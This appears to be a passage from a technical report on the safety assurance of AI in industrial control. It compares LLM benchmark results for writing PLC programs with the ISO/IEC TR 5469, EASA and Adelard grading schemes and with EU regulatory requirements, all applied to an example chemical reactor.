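Newer models do much better on these tasks. In *PLCWorld*, GPT-4o (2024) succeeded in 2% of cases and GPT-5.5 (2026) in 63%. Part of this gain came from following the required format, since 85% of GPT-4o's cases involved programs that failed a basic check before they could run. But among the cases that passed this check, the share that failed or broke a safety rule also dropped, from 88% to 37%. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these results may understate what the best models can do.

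On Chen and colleagues' tasks, the gain between the same two models was much smaller, with the success rate rising from 73% to 84%. GPT-4o reached 83% with CycleGen, so using the older model better helped almost as much as replacing it. If the failure rate kept falling as it did between the two models, from 27% to 16% in about two years, it would take about 20 years to reach one in 2,000. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the *PLCWorld* results suggest that progress can be much faster.

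A model that succeeds more often on average can also make more dangerous errors. On the hard material-handling tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 4%, but Gemini's programs broke safety rules slightly more often. On the hard motion-control tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke safety rules in 65% of the cases that ran, compared with 38% for GPT-4o's. A program that does very little has fewer chances to do something dangerous, so a more capable model can break safety rules more often until it can complete the task properly.

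Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in all 138 of its easy material-handling cases, but this is too few to show with 95% confidence that it meets even the reactor's least demanding limit of one failure in 100. If the cases were independent, they would show only that its failure rate was below about one in 46. They were not fully independent, because the model wrote only 45 programs for them.

Better models would still make the remaining work easier. If the share of unsafe programs fell from 17% to 1.7%, review and testing would need to catch 94% of them, and engineers could demonstrate that with about 50 planted faults instead of 500. They would first need to show that the share had fallen for their own plant, because a higher average score on a public benchmark would not establish that.

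## What standards and regulators require of each role

The calculations for the example reactor give each role an error limit. ISO/IEC, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Adelard have each published a scheme that instead sorts AI components into levels. A component's level helps determine what evidence its developers need, but none of the schemes attaches an error rate to a level. The schemes also use different criteria, so they can classify the same component differently.

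### Three ways to grade a component

ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety, TR 5469, grades AI by its connection to a safety function. It has six usage levels, which also appear in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- A1: the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- A2: the AI is part of a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically. Diagnostics are the usual example.
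- B1 and B2: engineers use the AI only while developing a safety-related system. B1 applies if the resulting function can make decisions automatically, and B2 if it cannot.
- C: the AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
- D: the AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because designers have separated it sufficiently and limited its behaviour.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how people and machines share the work. At level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person. At level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

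Adelard's levels depend on what the AI may do without approval. At the "information" level, it supplies facts for operators to interpret. At the "advice" level, it suggests actions, and operators review and actively accept each one. "Limited control" covers simple actions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator while an operator watches and can veto the action. "Full autonomy" covers complex plans that affect several systems, usually with little oversight.

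The table shows where the reactor's components fit in each scheme. The placements are interpretations, because EASA wrote its levels for aviation and Adelard wrote theirs for nuclear sites. A "trip" here is a separate conventional shutdown system that can prevent a runaway without the AI.

| Component at the reactor | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | EASA | Adelard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that recommends a response to a disturbance | A2 without a trip, C with one | 1 | Advice |
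| Monitor that alerts operators | A2 without a trip, C with one | 1 | Advice |
| Monitor that shuts the reactor down | A1 | 2 or 3, depending on oversight | Limited control |
| Controller that moves the cooling valve | A1 without a trip, C with one | 2 or 3, depending on oversight | Limited control |
| Controller that plans feed, pumps and cooling together | A1 without a trip, C with one | 2 or 3, depending on oversight | Full autonomy |
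| Assistant that drafts code for a safety function | B1 | A tool, which EASA handles separately | Advice |

Adding a trip moves the valve controller from A1 to C under TR 5469 but doesn't change its level under the EASA and Adelard schemes. Adding an "accept" button that operators must press before the valve moves makes the controller an adviser under those two schemes, but only moves it from A1 to A2 under TR 5469. TR 5469 better reflects the protection at this plant, because a trip is an independent barrier and a button that operators always press is not.

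### Disagreement over monitors

Monitors are the hardest components to classify. Adelard treats highlighting anomalies and predicting maintenance as advice, the same level as recommending a valve position. ISO/IEC give diagnostics as an example of A2, but add that the assessment can depend on whether the diagnostic is critical to safety or contributes only a little to it.

Flehmig and colleagues classify their hydrogen-leak monitor as level D, but level C seems to fit better. They chose D because the monitor only informs operators, while a conventional system carries out the emergency shutdown. However, level D requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function, and the monitor is meant to make operators act before the gas reaches the shutdown threshold. If it works, the shutdown system has to act less often. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the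 demand rate on a safety system.

Flehmig and colleagues could reply that the shutdown works the same way whatever the monitor forecasts. That is a good reason to accept the design, but it doesn't rule out level C, which covers AI that affects a safety function only indirectly.

EASA's level 0 requires that users do not deal with the AI directly and that the AI have no link to decision-making. A monitor that sends its score to the plant's ordinary alarm screen fails the second condition if the alarm prompts an operator to act. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unsigned blog post summarising the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that only the first condition separates level 0 from level 1. A developer relying on it might therefore claim level 0 for such a monitor.

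Even when schemes agree on a monitor's level, that level is a poor guide to how reliable the monitor must be. EASA and Adelard would each put the reactor's monitor at the same level as its assistant, but under the original assumptions about operators, the monitor can miss only one disturbance in 400, while the assistant can be wrong once in 100.

### Evidence under TR 5469

The required evidence depends on the class of AI technology as well as its usage level. ISO/IEC sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the extra methods needed. For class III, engineers know of no suitable set of methods.

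One component can contain parts that belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

Combining the levels and classes gives these results:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing risk-reduction concepts | An "appropriate set of requirements" | No known method in January 2024 |
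| D | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts |

The five levels from A1 to C share a row because ISO/IEC give them the same entries. The effectiveness of the extra methods can vary between levels, but the table in TR 5469 does not specify how much more evidence A1 needs than C. The only sharp boundary is between C and D. At level D, a developer can use even class III technology and let the model keep learning in service, while at every other level the model must stop learning before use. If the hydrogen monitor belongs at level C, its developers would need to show that its neural networks are class II or better, which they would not need to do at level D.

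For class II technology, engineers have to work out the requirements themselves. ISO/IEC divide the work into three stages, which are acquiring data, deriving a model from it and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers choose desirable properties, methods that support them and criteria for accepting the results. At the reactor, one desirable property might be that the data covers every known kind of cooling disturbance. The method could be to count recorded and simulated blocked lines, and the criterion could be a minimum number. ISO/IEC leave that number to the engineers, who would have to justify it from the tolerable rate of runaways.

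TR 5469 is advisory, and ISO/IEC call its classification an example. They also note that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI when the report was written, and that some standards explicitly forbid its use. A more formal document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still a draft. Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on the text. In June, workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed TS 22440 as a draft, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, 2026). Flehmig and colleagues still described it as a committee draft in October. Suppliers can follow the draft but cannot yet claim to comply with a published specification.

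### Evidence in aviation

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the AI. Developers have to describe what the system is for, the conditions it can handle and the data behind it. They also need tests that cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and a way to detect drift after the system enters service.

Claims about the human role also need evidence. EASA considers placing a person "in the loop" insufficient on its own, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. At the reactor, a developer who relied on operators to catch 95% of wrong advice would have to defend that figure, which would be difficult without a trial because none of the measured catch rates described earlier was above 57%.

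EASA's requirements for AI tools, such as software that helps engineers design or inspect equipment, depend on whether people check the outputs. If people fully and independently verify them, the tool may not need qualification, which is formal evidence that its users can rely on it. If a safety-related activity relies on an output without that verification, EASA would require qualification to a level that matches the risk.

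It is hard to make a check either full or independent. The check on the gripper program was not independent, because the same model wrote the program and the properties. The check in the weld-inspection proposal would not be full, because a radiographer would see only a sample of the cleared films. If an aircraft manufacturer inspected parts this way, EASA's principle would call for the tool to be qualified.

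EASA (2026) released its latest guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The previous issue covered levels 1 and 2. The new draft adds level 3, in which the user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge.

According to mefby's summary, the draft also gives each AI system an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could cause. This level is separate from the system's role. An adviser that could contribute to a crash might therefore need more evidence than an autonomous system with a trivial job. The summary describes three further proposals that bear on the reactor:

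- An independent "operational oversight system" could replace a watching person at level 3. This resembles the guards described earlier, and its designers would face the same questions about shared sensors and fallbacks.
- Developers could run an AI system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. For the reactor's assistant, two disturbances a year would supply little evidence this way.
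- If AI clearly makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one step. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures and would set a minimum level.

The last proposal would formally relax the requirements for a system because of its benefits. For comparison, dropping one SIL allows ten times as many dangerous failures, so EASA would need good evidence of the benefit.

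### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA's concept papers are advisory, but parts of them can become binding on individual projects. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements that EASA imposes on an aircraft or system with a novel feature that existing rules do not cover.

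General rules will take longer. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal prepares for rules on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming" (EASA, quoted in Bailey, 2026, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Those rules would cover advisers and closely supervised systems rather than controllers that run alone.

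The consultation lasted three months, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA's plan for the wider work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, including those for aircraft design, pilots, air traffic control and drones.

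Industry is also preparing a standard for developing aviation AI, ED-324/ARP6983, through working groups of EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE, an engineering society. According to ELISA, as of June 2026 the groups planned to publish it at the end of the year. Until then, applicants have to agree on methods with EASA case by case.

### Adelard's limits on autonomy

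Each of Adelard's levels adds problems to those of the level below. At the information level, operators can usually check what the AI tells them against other sources. Adelard think a sufficient justification may be fairly simple for a system that only retrieves documents, but much harder for one that summarises them.

At the advice level, operators also need to understand why the AI suggests an action, and Adelard doubts that current explanation methods can tell them. Limited control has the advantage that engineers can list the main ways an output can be wrong, such as a valve position that is too high or too low, but they cannot easily predict when it will be wrong. A trained model may also be so sensitive to noise that its output swings back and forth while the plant is steady.

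Adelard treats full autonomy as a different kind of problem because developers can specify such a system only through broad goals and states to avoid. Those goals easily omit something that a person would consider obvious. For example, a planning controller told to minimise the reactor's energy use while keeping the temperature below 95 °C might switch off a spare pump that operators need in an emergency.

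Adelard also argue that a guard on such a system can only react, because if engineers cannot tell whether a planned sequence is safe, the guard has to wait until the plant approaches an unsafe state. This is too pessimistic where engineers have a good model of the plant. A Simplex guard at the reactor would check each action before the plant carries it out, so it would not need to judge the whole plan. Adelard's argument is much stronger for systems whose physics nobody can model well, such as a robot clearing debris from an old nuclear building.

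They expect full autonomy to be acceptable only where every possible behaviour is safe, such as for a robot in an enclosed space, unless methods for assuring AI improve significantly. They recommend that researchers first develop and try out methods for systems up to limited control. Adelard's levels have no legal force, but the ALARP duty on British nuclear operators applies whatever technology they use.

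### Road vehicles

The main specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, appeared in 2024. It is voluntary and covers safety-related AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It supplements two standards, ISO 26262 for faults in vehicle electronics and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when a system has no fault but performs poorly. For example, ISO 21448 covers the hazard that arises when a camera works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog.

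ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent of Adelard's four levels. The AI's role affects the requirements mainly through ISO 26262, which grades each hazard by its severity, how often drivers encounter the situation, and how easily the driver or others could prevent harm. A false lane-departure warning would usually receive a low grade because it is easy to ignore, while a sudden, powerful steering movement at high speed would receive a high one because the driver has little time to react. Like the reactor calculations, this method depends on how well people will respond in the time available, which engineers may overestimate.

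### European Union law

The AI Act is binding, and its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Such a component is high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product laws. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if it helps run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

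Under this definition, a component can be high-risk without controlling anything. The Act's preamble lists systems that monitor water pressure as examples of safety components. At the reactor, whether a component is high-risk depends as much on the industry and product as on its role. Chemical plants are not on the list of critical infrastructure, but a component that protects a pressure vessel might be high-risk through the EU's law on pressure equipment.

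The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Developers must also declare the system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum. A declared accuracy of 99.9% would not give a reactor controller's rate of dangerous failures per hour.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

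The Act applies to aircraft by a separate route. It amends the EU's basic aviation law, so its requirements take effect through EASA's rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows how the agency was matching its guidance to individual articles of the Act. The proposed checks include one for the loss of human skills, a risk that also applies to the reactor's operators.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also requires designers to keep machinery with such behaviour within its defined task and space, and to make it possible to correct the machinery at all times. It is debatable whether a model that stops learning before installation counts as self-evolving. If it does not, many industrial models would not need the independent assessment,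 although their errors are just as hard to predict.

### What is binding in October 2026

| Document | Status | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None until EASA adopts rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Advisory | EASA can impose parts of it on a project through special conditions |
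| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft | Shows what EASA may ask for at level 3 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Publication planned for the end of 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, advisory | A framework for engineers to adapt |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | No published text to comply with |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | Binding only if a contract or regulator requires it |
| Adelard's levels | Advisory | Input to Britain's nuclear regulator |

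The December 2025 guidance from the cyber security agencies is advisory too. Few of these documents would oblige the reactor's owner to do anything specific about its AI today. The owner still has a general duty to run a hazardous plant safely, and if it ignored published advice, an investigator could well ask why after an accident.

### Whether grading by role rewards mislabelling

If advisers need less evidence than controllers, developers have a reason to call a controller an adviser. They can add an "accept" button, state that an operator reviews every action, and claim the lower level. At the reactor, a developer who assumed without evidence that operators catch 95% of the assistant's errors would need 299 failure-free trials instead of about 6,000. If the assistant were wrong once in 100 times and operators always pressed "accept", the reactor would have a runaway every 50 years on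 average.

The definitions used in role-based grading describe what people do, whatever the product's label. Adelard's advice level requires operators to review and interpret each output, so pressing a button by reflex does not qualify. An assessor who investigates how operators actually work can therefore detect deliberate mislabelling. But neither Adelard nor EASA states how many errors people must catch before a system counts as advisory, so two developers could still grade the same system differently if one is more optimistic about how many errors operators will catch.

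Another reply is that role is only one part of the assessment. A separate grade for the harm a failure could cause, as in EASA's draft, would keep the requirements high for an assistant that could lead operators into a runaway. This is a better safeguard, but only if assessors set the harm grade without assuming that operators will catch the errors. Otherwise, the same untested assumption lowers both the role grade and the harm grade.

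Under TR 5469, developers gain less from adding an "accept" button, because levels A1 and A2 have the same entries. The tempting label is level D, especially for a language model that might be class III. The hydrogen monitor shows that careful researchers can choose D for a component that seems to fit C, without intending to mislead.

Abandoning role-based grading would also remove a useful incentive to keep an assistant physically disconnected from the valve. Disconnection eliminates some failures, such as a malicious instruction moving the valve directly, but developers would get no credit for it if every component required the same evidence.

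A better solution is to credit developers only for human checking they have measured. The limit for the reactor's assistant would start at one wrong answer in 2,000, which assumes that operators catch no errors. If operators then caught 20 out of 20 realistic planted errors, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least 86% of errors, and the limit would relax to about one in 280. If they caught 59 out of 59, it would relax to about one in 100. A developer who added a button that operators pressed without thinking would fail the test and keep the original limit.
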